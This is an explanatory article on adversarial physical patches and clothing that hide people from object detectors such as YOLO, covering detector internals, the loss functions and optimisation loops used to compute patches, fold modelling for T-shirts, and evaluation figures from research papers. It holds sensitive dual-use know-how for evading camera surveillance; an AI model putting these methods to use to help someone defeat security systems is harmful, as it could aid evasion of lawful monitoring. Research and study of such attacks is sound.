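# Adversarial Physical Patches Against Object Detectors, and How the Law Treats Them

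## What detection-evading patterns are and how a detector works

Detection-evading patterns are printed, painted or worn designs that make object-detection software miss something people can plainly see, such as a person, a vehicle or a drone. An object detector is software that reports which objects an image contains and draws a box around each one. Police forces, shops, carmakers and armies run such software on pictures from their cameras. The pattern changes the numbers that the software calculates from the picture, and the software then reports nothing where the object is.

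In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing before a camera that fed a large video screen, where software drew a green box around him labeled "PERSON". The artist Simon Weckert then handed him a button-down shirt with blurry green and pink blots. The box vanished when Koebler held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he pulled it away. The screen showed him the whole time, so a guard watching it would have seen him even when the software did not detect him.

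Weckert made the shirt after the Berlin police put object-recognition cameras outside Kotbusser Tor, a busy subway stop. Such cameras can detect people lying on the ground, loitering or fighting, and their alerts can bring officers to the scene. It is unknown whether the shirt would work there. Weckert states on the shirt's page that the demonstrations use YOLO, a generic open-source detector, and that he makes no claim about any government system because outsiders cannot test one.

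### From image to report

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of detectors that process an image in a single pass, fast enough for live video. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a recent version, which serves as a worked example here.

The image first goes through a neural network, a long chain of numerical filters whose settings engineers have fitted to many labelled photographs. The network produces a fixed number of candidate boxes. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, the denser of YOLO26's two outputs has 8,400 candidates, one for each cell of three grids over the image (80 by 80, 40 by 40 and 20 by 20 cells). Each candidate has four numbers that define the box and one score for each class of object the detector can recognise, such as person, bicycle or dog. Nearly all of the 8,400 boxes cover pavement, sky or wall, and their scores are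 close to zero. Around a person, a cluster of neighbouring candidates has high scores.

Older versions also calculate an objectness score, the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, that a candidate box contains any object at all. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) attacked one of these versions, YOLOv5, in a mock-up of an unstaffed shop. Their paper, *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, gives its final score as objectness multiplied by class score, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.8 scores 0.72. The first printed patches against person detectors targeted objectness because lowering it lowers the final score for every class. More recent versions have no objectness score, so attackers now lower the class scores directly, as in the experiments of *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) and *Higher-Order Adversarial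 Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026).

The detector then discards any candidate box that scores below the confidence threshold, which the operator (the person or body running the detector) can choose. A low threshold detects more people but also mistakes more objects, such as coat stands, for people.

The surviving boxes still include duplicates, because several candidates fit the same person almost equally well. Non-maximum suppression reduces these to one box per object. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a fixed share, and repeats with the best remaining box. The final output is a short list of boxes, each with a label and a score, which other software can draw on a screen, write to a log or use to trigger an alarm.

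To hide a person, a pattern must push the score of every candidate box covering them below the threshold. If twelve boxes cover the wearer and the pattern lowers only eleven of them enough, the detector still reports the wearer. Non-maximum suppression would normally delete the twelfth box as a duplicate of a higher-scoring one, but no higher-scoring box remains. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, treats detectors as harder to fool than software that gives one label to a whole image, because the attacker must defeat many boxes at several scales.

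Not every detector uses all of these steps. Faster R-CNN, an older design, has two stages: one part of the network proposes regions that may contain something, and another classifies each region and adjusts its edges. Detectors descended from DETR, a design built on the transformer architecture, output a fixed set of predictions and need no non-maximum suppression, because training pairs each real object with exactly one prediction. YOLO26 has adopted this pairing for one of its two outputs. During training, its dense output may match up to ten candidates to each object, while the second output learns to give a single box per object. The second output is the default in use and returns at most 300 boxes. Jocher and colleagues keep the dense output as an option because it tends to be slightly more accurate, and some devices switch to it automatically because their software cannot run the other.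 An outsider who knows that a camera runs YOLO26 therefore does not know which output it uses, and the patch experiments on recent YOLO versions lower the scores in both.

### What an attacker can aim for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a model's prediction, although a person would still classify it as before. NIST classifies the use of such inputs as an evasion attack, which changes the model's input but not the trained model. Much early work altered the pixels of a stored image by amounts too small to notice. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) calls this a digital attack and contrasts it with a physical attack, in which the attacker changes the object itself or interferes with the lens before the camera forms an image. Faint changes spread over a whole picture rarely survive being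 photographed. An adversarial patch is instead a visible, bounded pattern, computed to make a vision model err when it appears in the scene.

An attacker can use a patch to try to make a detector report no box for an object that is present (a hiding attack), keep the box but change the label, or report an object where there is none. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) lists the same three outcomes.

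Na and colleagues tested all three attacks in the same setup, so their difficulty can be compared. They put real snacks and model fruit on a shelf under a webcam, added printed patches, and counted successes over 150 consecutive video frames for each combination. For the snacks, hiding a product worked in 69.1% of frames on average, creating a false product in 24.0%, and changing one product into another in 10.1%. For the fruit, the rates were 77.6%, 44.6% and 10.2%. Squares of random noise, used as a control, had almost no effect on this shelf.

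The ranking follows from how the detector scores objects. To hide an object, a patch only has to lower scores. To invent one, it must raise them at a place where the detector finds nothing of interest. Relabelling is hardest because the patch must preserve the box, lower the old class's score and raise a new class's score from near zero. Many failed attempts at relabelling simply hid the product. Results also varied widely around the averages, since a few target products were easy to invent and others never appeared at all.

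Success also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker has access only to the model's outputs, or to nothing. NIST places a range of gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the trained settings. An attacker with no access has to rely on transfer, which means computing the pattern on another detector and hoping that it works on the target. On digital test images of the snacks, a patch that Na and colleagues computed on YOLOv5 itself hid 91.1% of the products from YOLOv5. A patch they computed on Faster R-CNN hid 49.7% from YOLOv5, compared with 33.6% for random noise. Weckert's shirt is a white-box pattern on his own screen, but in front of a police camera it would be a black-box pattern, and its maker could not see even the outputs.

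### Four tasks that press coverage confuses

The word "surveillance" covers at least four separate tasks, and a pattern made for one may do nothing to the others. The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* opens with the claim that the right garment can make its wearer invisible to face recognition, but later reports a warning that a test against one object detector cannot show that a garment defeats face recognition in public. Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* has a subtitle about fooling facial recognition technology, but Cap_able, the Italian label it profiles, tests its knitwear on YOLO, which detects people and objects without identifying individuals.

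Detecting a person means reporting that a person is at a particular place in an image. Nearly all clothing with detection-evading patterns is designed to disrupt this task.

Face recognition software identifies whose face is in an image. It first finds a face, then converts it into a list of numbers (often 512 or more) and measures how closely that list resembles those of known people. Wei and colleagues treat attacks on face recognition as a separate field with two goals: dodging, where the system fails to identify the wearer, and impersonation, where it mistakes the wearer for someone else. These attacks use spectacle frames, hats, stickers and make-up. A shirt does not change the face, and a system that looks for faces directly does not need to detect a person first.

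A number-plate reader, known as ANPR in Britain and ALPR in the United States, is a camera system that automatically finds vehicles and reads their plates. A pattern across the bodywork might stop a detector from reporting a car but leave the plate legible, so the system could still read the plate unless it has to find the vehicle first.

Tracking follows a target through video by joining the boxes from successive frames into one path with a single identity. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) argue that this changes what counts as a successful attack. A tracker may gather evidence over dozens of frames, so a person who vanishes from one frame and returns in the next may not affect its results. Tracking suffers more when two people swap identities, or when a false path persists after the person has left. They therefore doubt that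 frame-by-frame results, which make up most of the early literature, reveal much about a working surveillance system.

### Measuring an attack

Papers measure a patch's effect in several ways, and the results can differ sharply for the same event. For example, a detector might score five people in a set of test images before and after each puts on a patch, and also mistake a coat stand for a person.

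| Box | Score without patch | Score with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Person B | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Person C | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Person D | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Person E | no box | no box |
| Coat stand | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.25. Recall is the share of the objects present that the detector reports. Without the patch, the detector reports four of the five objects, so recall is 80%. With the patch, it reports only A, and recall drops to 20%.

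Attack success rate is the share of test images or frames in which the attack achieves its aim, but papers differ over what they count. The detector no longer reports three of the four people it reported at first, which gives 75%. The formula of Na and colleagues instead measures the share of all objects present that go unreported. This gives 80%, because it counts Person E as hidden by the patch, although the detector never found E. The threshold has a larger effect than the formula. At 0.10 the detector would still report B and C, and the 75% would fall to 25%.

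Average precision (AP) summarises accuracy over all thresholds. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right. In its simplest form, the calculation goes down the list of boxes from the highest score, notes the precision each time another real person turns up, enters zero for anyone the detector never finds, and takes the mean. Without the patch, the five values are 1, 1, 1, 4/5 and 0, and AP is 0.76. With the patch, they are 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 0, and AP is 0.64. The patch hid three of four people but lowered AP by only 0.12, because only one false alarm ranks above them. On a real test set, thousands of false candidates also have low scores, so AP falls much further. An operator with a fixed threshold still needs to know recall at that threshold, which AP does not measure.

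Any such figure also needs a clean baseline and a control. Even with no attack, the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5 AP (out of 100) on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Any square that covers part of an object also makes it harder to detect, whatever the square contains. In digital tests by Na and colleagues, a computed patch hid 73.7% of snacks from Faster R-CNN, but random noise hid 65.7%.

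### What the pattern leaves untouched

A detection-evading pattern on a shirt affects only the automatic detection step, so its value depends on how much an operator relies on that step. Where the operator stores all footage, the wearer is still recorded, and anybody watching live or afterwards will find the wearer easily. Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveillance* (2026) noted that the most obvious thing in Weckert's own tests was how badly he stood out to the human eye. Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that a detector may itself trigger recording or alerts. If a camera saves video only after a detection, a successful hiding attack could leave no footage, and a guard who sees only alerts would have no reason to look. Many sites also pair ordinary cameras with thermal ones, and a test in visible light gives little evidence of how a pattern performs against those.

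### CV Dazzle and computed patterns

The idea of being visible to people but not to software is older than current detectors. The artist Adam Harvey began *CV Dazzle* in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University and named it after the dazzle paint on First World War ships. It targeted the Viola-Jones face detector, then very widely used. That detector passes each part of an image through about 20 to 25 stages of scoring, which check for a typical arrangement of light and dark: dark eye sockets, a bright and stable nose bridge, shadow under the nose, and left-right symmetry. A person can understand these features and work against them, as Harvey did with make-up and hair, for example by putting light colours where the detector looks for dark ones and covering part of the nose bridge.

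Harvey used a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and selects variants, to find which faces the detector responded to most strongly, and people then designed the looks. Four of the first five looks blocked all four standard detection profiles that Harvey tested, and the other, the first look, blocked three. The looks were meant to stop face detection, and with it any recognition that depends on it. Harvey complains that writers keep confusing the two. He also made HyperFace, a decoy textile print in which the same detector found many nonexistent faces. He never sold it, saying that its value as camouflage was temporary and had passed.

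Unlike earlier detectors, neural networks have no readable list of the features they use. Their filters contain millions of fitted numbers, and a designer cannot tell from these which colours on a shirt will lower the detector's score for a person. Simon Weckert told Dezeen, in *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, that one cannot design against machine perception by eye. He made his pattern by repeatedly generating a candidate, measuring how confidently the detector still found the person, and adjusting the pattern. He used open-source code that a research group had published for this purpose.

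A computed pattern is as closely tied to the detector it targets as the painted face was. By 2016, security systems had moved on to other detectors, and Harvey has advised against using his first five looks since that year. He attributes most reports that CV Dazzle "doesn't work" to people trying an old look on a new algorithm.

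## How a patch is computed

Engineers train a detector by adjusting the network's weights, the millions of fitted numbers in its filters, until its output for a fixed set of photographs matches the labels. An attacker computes a patch in a similar way, but leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the colours of the patch until the output is wrong. Both procedures lower a number called the loss, which measures how far the current result is from the goal. In a hiding attack, most of the loss is the score that the detector gives to the people in the pictures.

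### The optimisation loop

The attacker needs a copy of a detector, a collection of photographs of people, and a square of random colours as the first patch. A program then repeats these steps:

1. Run the detector on the clean photographs and store the box around each person.
2. Paste the patch onto each person at a fixed place relative to the box, scaled to the person's size.
3. Vary the angle, size and brightness of each pasted copy at random and add some noise.
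4. Run the detector on the altered photographs and calculate the loss from its scores.
5. Work out how each pixel of the patch should change to lower the loss, and change it slightly.

The last step uses the gradient, a list with one entry for every colour value in the patch. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) used patches of 250 by 150 pixels with three colour channels, so the gradient had 112,500 entries. Testing the values one at a time would take 112,500 runs of the detector for a single step. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, calculates all the entries in one backward pass from the loss through the detector to the patch. It needs a usable slope at every operation on the way, including pasting, rotating and brightening the patch. Wu and colleagues computed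 their patches using 10,000 photographs containing people from the COCO collection, going through the set up to 400 times.

The backward pass requires the detector's weights, so the basic loop is a white-box method. An attacker without the weights can estimate the gradient, as in *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), or compute the patch on another detector and rely on it also working against the target.

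### From printed glasses to stickers

The loop grew out of attacks on software that recognises faces or gives one label to a whole image. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first let their program alter every pixel of a face in a stored image. These changes defeated face recognition every time and averaged only 1.7 per pixel. Printing and scanning a picture altered pixels by 22.9 on average, so they confined the changes to a pair of glasses frames, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours of the frames change freely. A printed pair cost about 22 US cents. Three of the researchers wore the frames before a camera, at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, and two networks misidentified them in 80% to 100% of the images. The 80% result required larger frames. Impersonating a chosen person succeeded in 16% to 100% of images, depending on the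 wearer and the target.

To make the frames work in more than one photograph, Sharif and colleagues added up the loss over a set of images of the wearer. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method called expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y \mid t(x'))\big]$$

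Here x′ is the pattern and t is one transformation, such as a particular angle, distance and lighting. T is the whole range of transformations, with a probability for each. P is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label y for the transformed pattern, and E is the average over T. No computer can average over every possible transformation, so the program averages over a random sample at each step. Athalye and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for visible difference from the original object, to keep the changes subtle.

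"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle with surface colours computed to make a network label it a rifle, and a baseball with colours computed to make the network label it an espresso. In 100 photographs of the turtle from varied viewpoints, the network labelled it a rifle in 82, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. In 100 photographs of the baseball, the network labelled it an espresso in 59 and gave it another wrong label in 31. Prints with ordinary colours always received the right label. Fooling the network from a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change to the object.

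Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on subtlety. Their patch replaces part of the picture outright, and the average runs over photographs and positions as well as transformations:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

The operation A applies transformation t to patch p and pastes the result into photograph x at position l. Because the average covers many photographs, the patch does not depend on a particular scene, so one person can compute it and share it for others to print. In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. After a printed sticker was put on the table, the label was "toaster" with 99% confidence. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster was much less effective. A hiding attack uses the same average, but replaces the probability of the chosen label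 with the detector's score for people and minimises the result.

### Hiding people from YOLOv2

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, applied the method to people. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which are always octagonal and usually red. People vary in clothing, size and pose, and have no obvious fixed spot for a patch. The researchers placed theirs, a square of about 40 by 40 cm when printed, at the centre of each box that the detector drew. They used the detector's own boxes, so nobody had to label the photographs by hand. Their target was YOLOv2, an early version of YOLO with an objectness score, and their loss has three terms:

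$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

L_obj is the highest objectness score among all candidate boxes in the image, and lowering it hides people from the detector. The other two terms keep the pattern printable and easy to photograph. The researchers set the weights on those two terms, α and β, by trial.

L_tv is the total variation, a measure of how abruptly the colours change from one pixel to the next:

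$$L_{tv} = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(p_{i,j}-p_{i+1,j})^2+(p_{i,j}-p_{i,j+1})^2}$$

For each pixel, the formula squares the differences in brightness from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, adds the squares and takes the square root. It then sums the results over all pixels. Take a grey patch of 2 by 2 pixels, with brightness 0.9 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.6 and 0.5 in the bottom row. The top-left pixel differs by 0.3 from the one below and by 0.4 from the one to its right, which gives √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The top-right pixel equals the one below it and adds nothing. The bottom-left pixel differs by 0.1 from the one to its right and adds 0.1. The bottom-right pixel has no neighbour below or to the right, so the total is 0.6. A black-and-white checkerboard of the same size would score √2 + 1 + 1, or about 3.41, and a uniform square would score 0. The term steers the program away from speckled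 patterns, which cameras cannot capture accurately.

L_nps is the non-printability score. It adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour in C, a set of colours that a printer can produce:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p}\ \min_{c\in C}|p-c|$$

If a printer could produce only the greys 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the same small patch would score 0.1 for the 0.9 pixel, 0.1 for the 0.6 pixel and 0 for the others. Sharif and colleagues had introduced both terms for their glasses, with a slightly different printability formula. They found the printable colours by printing a palette, photographing it, and reducing more than 10,000 distinct colours to 30.

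### Why lowering the top score is not enough

The loss has to account for every candidate box, because the detector reports a person if even one box survives. Suppose three boxes on one person score 0.92, 0.71 and 0.40, and the confidence threshold is 0.5. Without a patch, the threshold removes the 0.40 box, non-maximum suppression deletes the 0.71 box as a duplicate, and the detector reports the person with a score of 0.92. If a patch lowers the best score to 0.30 and leaves the others unchanged, the threshold removes that box too. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the 0.71 box, because no higher-scoring box remains, and the detector reports the person with a score of 0.71. To hide the person, the patch must lower the 0.92 score by more than 0.42 and the 0.71 score by more than 0.21, without raising the 0.40 score above 0.5.

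The objectness term of Thys and colleagues contains only the highest score in the image. This can still work because the program finds the highest score again at every step. Once the top box drops below 0.71, its neighbour has the highest score, and the next steps lower that one. *AdvART* (2023) also uses only the top box, to speed up each step. The weakness of this approach is that each step lowers one box's score without accounting for the effect on the others.

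Wu and colleagues add up a penalty over every candidate box instead:

$$\sum_i \max(S_i+1,\,0)^2$$

S is the raw score before conversion to a scale from 0 to 1. The usual conversion turns a raw score of 0 into 0.5 and −1 into about 0.27. The three boxes have raw scores of about 2.44, 0.90 and −0.41, and penalties of 11.85, 3.59 and 0.35. All three affect the same step, and the highest-scoring box has the most influence. Boxes that already score below 0.27 add no penalty, so the program does not use the patch's limited area to lower them further.

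### What the 2019 patch achieved

Thys and colleagues compared patches optimized with three versions of the score term against a square of random noise. They pasted each patch onto people in the test images of the Inria pedestrian dataset. They treated the detector's output on the clean images as the truth, so the figures without a patch are 100 by definition.

| Patch | Recall at threshold 0.4 (%) | AP |
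|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| Computed to lower the class score | 77.6 | 82.1 |
| Computed to lower objectness × class score | 39.3 | 42.8 |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.5 | 25.5 |

Covering part of a person with noise removed about 13% of the detections, while the best computed patch removed about 74%, so most of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering the person. Patches computed to lower only the class score did little better than noise, because they tended to make the detector label the person as another object. One patch computed on the product of the class and objectness scores resembled a teddy bear, which is one of YOLOv2's classes, and the detector labelled it as one.

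These figures come from digital images. For the physical test, the researchers filmed people holding a printed patch and wrote that it seemed to work quite well, but they did not count frames or give a success rate. Wu and colleagues made the same criticism. The footage showed that the patch had to be in the right place, which is consistent with the digital tests, where the patch was usually off-centre when it failed. The patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. The researchers randomly rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees each way but did not simulate folds in cloth, a problem for clothing that later work worked on.

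Wu and colleagues added stricter controls. On YOLOv2, average precision (AP) for people was 63.6 without a patch, 52.0 with random noise, 48.0 with plain grey and 10.7 with the computed patch. They also tested a crop from Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, because its figures and umbrellas looked like the computed pattern. The crop lowered AP to 43.4 on YOLOv2, but across the detectors it did not consistently lower AP more than grey did. An image that looks like the computed patch to a human can therefore lack most of its effect.

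Later experiments differ on which score is best to lower. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) also found that objectness mattered most. *Patch of Invisibility*, which uses only natural-looking patterns, got worse results from lowering objectness alone than from lowering the product of both scores. In shop experiments, Na and colleagues found that lowering objectness worked well against YOLOv5, but lowering the class score worked better against Faster R-CNN. They attribute this to Faster R-CNN's separate classification stage, which means a low objectness score may not determine the result. The best score to target thus seems to depend on the detector's design. Of the nine earlier methods that Cao, Zhang and colleagues list in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), four lower objectness alone.

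### Why such patterns exist

Researchers do not agree on why detectors are sensitive to patches. Most of the theory concerns faint changes spread over a whole image and networks that give the image one label. A patch is a large change in a small area, so a full explanation also has to cover how a small area can affect so much of the output.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed networks' sensitivity to small changes to their largely linear arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If 10,000 inputs each shift by 0.01 in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights average 0.5 in size, the sum rises by 50, although no single input has changed noticeably. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its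 altered version. It found that the two images lay in different linear regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This refutes the strict form of the explanation, though small effects could still add up in a roughly linear network.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took another view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but that people do not notice. Networks learn these patterns because training rewards any useful signal, and an attacker can reverse them without changing what a person sees. In one experiment, they picked a random new label for each training image and altered the image faintly until a standard network gave it that label. To a person, the images looked mislabelled with their new labels. A new network trained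 only on this set still classified unaltered test images with good accuracy, so the faint patterns must carry real information. In another experiment, they filtered such patterns out of the training images, and ordinary training then produced a network that was much harder to fool.

The result from Ilyas and colleagues also helps explain transfer, because two detectors trained on similar photographs will learn similar faint patterns. They acknowledged that there may be other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights.

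A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary images, but an attacker can add up many small contributions that all push the same way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) represented 100 features with 20 units in a toy network and found that more superposition generally made the network easier to attack. Training on attacked inputs reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only how such training affected superposition, which they had to measure indirectly.

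Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on small networks from the arrangement of their features. The attacks found by a standard program had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the calculated ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0. As the arrangements in separately trained networks became more alike, the transfer of attacks between them rose from 5% to 98%. The researchers describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability. Their explanation is compatible with the account by Ilyas and colleagues, since the interfering features may themselves be faint patterns in the data.

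Brown and colleagues suggested that patches work because a classifier must pick the most prominent item in a picture, and a patch can be more prominent than any real object. This fits the toaster sticker but does not explain why a hiding patch removes a person's box without producing one of its own. *PatchGuard* (2020) points to the receptive field, the area of the image that can influence one unit in the network. In the classifier ResNet-50, each final feature has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the network's usual 224-by-224 input, so a small patch can affect nearly every feature. The patch's influence on each feature falls quickly with distance from the centre of the receptive field, which may be why the off-centre patches in the Inria images failed.

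In single-pass detectors such as YOLO, each predicted box depends partly on the image around it. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (2019) shows that an attacker can exploit this dependence. The older R-CNN ran the network separately on each proposed region and did not have this weakness.

*AdvSerial* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a printed patch and real photographs. The patch shifted the network's internal representation of people in a consistent direction, though in some scenes the representation hardly moved. Average confidence in the person class fell from 84.3% to 39.4%, and 392 of 525 photographs with the patch scored below 0.5. The shift shows where in the network the patch acts, but the linear, faint-pattern and superposition accounts could each explain it.

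### Attacking box position and non-maximum suppression

Recent losses target more than the score. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that a detector can compensate when an attack disturbs only one of its stages. Their method, TriPatch, combines three attack terms with a fourth term for appearance:

$$L = \lambda_{det}L_{det} + \lambda_{iou}L_{iou} + \lambda_{nms}L_{nms} + \lambda_{app}L_{app}$$

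- L_det is the average score of the candidate boxes that the detector labels as a person and that exceed a threshold.
- L_iou multiplies each of those scores by the box's overlap with the person's true box. Overlap here means intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. The term falls when a confident box moves off the person or changes shape.
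- L_nms takes pairs of high-scoring boxes and adds a penalty that grows with their overlap and with both scores.
- L_app keeps the average brightness near the middle of the range, preserves some variety of colour and smooths the pattern. It replaces the total variation and non-printability terms.

Box position matters only in combination with the score. Cao and colleagues tried lowering the overlap alone and could not hide a person even in a single image. The overlap fell to about 0.6, but the score stayed high enough for the detector to keep the box. They therefore use a loss that multiplies objectness, class score and overlap for each box, and they lower the largest product.

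The purpose of the L_nms term is less clear. Yan and colleagues write that it spreads boxes apart or makes them overlap enough to delete one another. These are opposite effects, and the formula rewards only the spreading. Suppose the 0.92 and 0.71 boxes from the earlier example overlap by 0.8, and non-maximum suppression deletes duplicates that overlap by more than 0.5. The pair adds 0.56 to the loss. If the overlap drops to 0.3, the pair adds only 0.39, but non-maximum suppression keeps both boxes, and the detector reports the person twice. The term can help hide someone only by lowering the boxes' scores, which are also in the formula.

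In the published tests, the method still lowered AP more than the other methods did. The table compares it with the objectness method of Thys and colleagues and with T-SEA, an earlier method designed for transfer. Yan and colleagues measured all the AP figures on Inria images, and AP without a patch is again 100.

| Detector | Thys and colleagues' method | T-SEA | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 5.66 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
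| YOLOv4 | 19.67 | 23.08 | 18.87 |
| YOLOv5 | 13.39 | 8.76 | 6.19 |
| YOLOv8 | 16.24 | 12.35 | 7.42 |
| YOLOv9 | 15.78 | 11.89 | 6.95 |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.41 | 31.16 | 28.40 |

Removing any of the three attack terms weakened the patch against YOLOv5. TriPatch's advantage is clear on the newer YOLO versions but under one point on YOLOv4. Its figures are white-box results, because each patch was computed on the same detector it attacks, although the paper's threat model is an attacker without access to the detector's internals. The same attack can score very differently in different papers. The 2019 method left YOLOv2 with an AP of 5.66 in the TriPatch paper and 25.5 in its original test.

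AP is also a poor measure for an attack that moves or splits boxes. Cao and colleagues point out that a detector may report a person as several small boxes, or as one box around the upper body. AP counts these as detection failures, but a car would still brake. They propose counting the attack as successful on an image only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box. With a patch computed and tested on YOLOv3-tiny, a small version of YOLO, they lowered AP to 3.2, but in about a quarter of the images every person still had at least one overlapping box. Their measure may understate the attack's success, since a neighbour's box that touches a hidden person also counts against the attack. TriPatch has two terms that move boxes, so its low AP may overstate how often people disappear.

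For their physical test, Yan and colleagues printed a 24 by 24 cm patch and ran 20 trials at each combination of three distances and three angles. They report high success rates, highest when the wearer faced the camera from 1 to 1.5 m away. They tested no farther than 1.5 m, and most surveillance cameras film people from much farther away.

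## Clothing, vehicle wraps and patterns for unknown detectors

The easiest patch to make work is a flat square worn on the chest and optimised against a detector the attacker owns. On a street, cloth folds as the wearer moves, cameras film from the side and from behind, a strange pattern attracts attention, and the attacker rarely knows which detector the operator runs. Researchers have mostly dealt with these problems by including them in the optimisation, so that the program searches for a pattern that works despite them.

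### Folds in cloth

Thys and colleagues tested their patch on a flat piece of cardboard. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) recomputed that kind of patch on their own footage, printed it on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. The patch hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames. Simulated rotation and scaling move the whole patch evenly, whereas a wrinkle moves neighbouring points by different amounts.

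To record how cloth moves, they printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and filmed a moving person in 40 short videos. Software located the corners of the squares, a grid of 8 by 16 points, and matched them between frames. A thin plate spline, a standard method for warping images, then estimated how every point between the corners had moved:

$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,U(\lVert \hat{p}_i - p\rVert), \qquad U(r) = r^2\log r$$

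Here p is a point on the shirt with coordinates φ and ψ, and Δ is its movement in one direction. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole shirt evenly. Each term in the sum adds a bend that depends on the distance from corner i. The program solves linear equations to find the coefficients a and c with which each corner moves to its position in the film.

During optimisation, the program warps the pattern in these recorded ways before pasting it onto the wearer. The loss is the highest person score in the frame, averaged over frames and simulated conditions, plus a total variation term. Xu and colleagues replaced the non-printability score with a formula that predicts how each colour will come out on cloth, which they fitted using a printed palette of 960 colours.

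For the physical test, they filmed 24 videos of two or three people, one of them wearing the printed shirt. A frame counted as a success if the detector missed the wearer but still found the person in ordinary clothes. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 24 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
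| Xu and colleagues, without folds | 48 | 37 | 34 | 26 |
| Xu and colleagues, with folds | 74 | 57 | 61 | 47 |

Modelling the folds raised the success rate of the worn shirts by about 20 percentage points. But the confidence threshold was 0.7, which is high enough to make hiding easier. The shirt worked well only within 20 degrees of a frontal view and within 4 m. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 m the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, which hides part of the shirt, success was 32%.

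### Patterns that cover the whole garment

A camera beside the wearer sees only a slice of a chest patch. Repeating the patch across the cloth does not fully solve this, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, measured this on YOLOv2. The complete patch of Thys and colleagues lowered average precision (AP) from 100 to 35.2, but pieces cut at random from a sheet of repeated patches lowered it only to 82.7.

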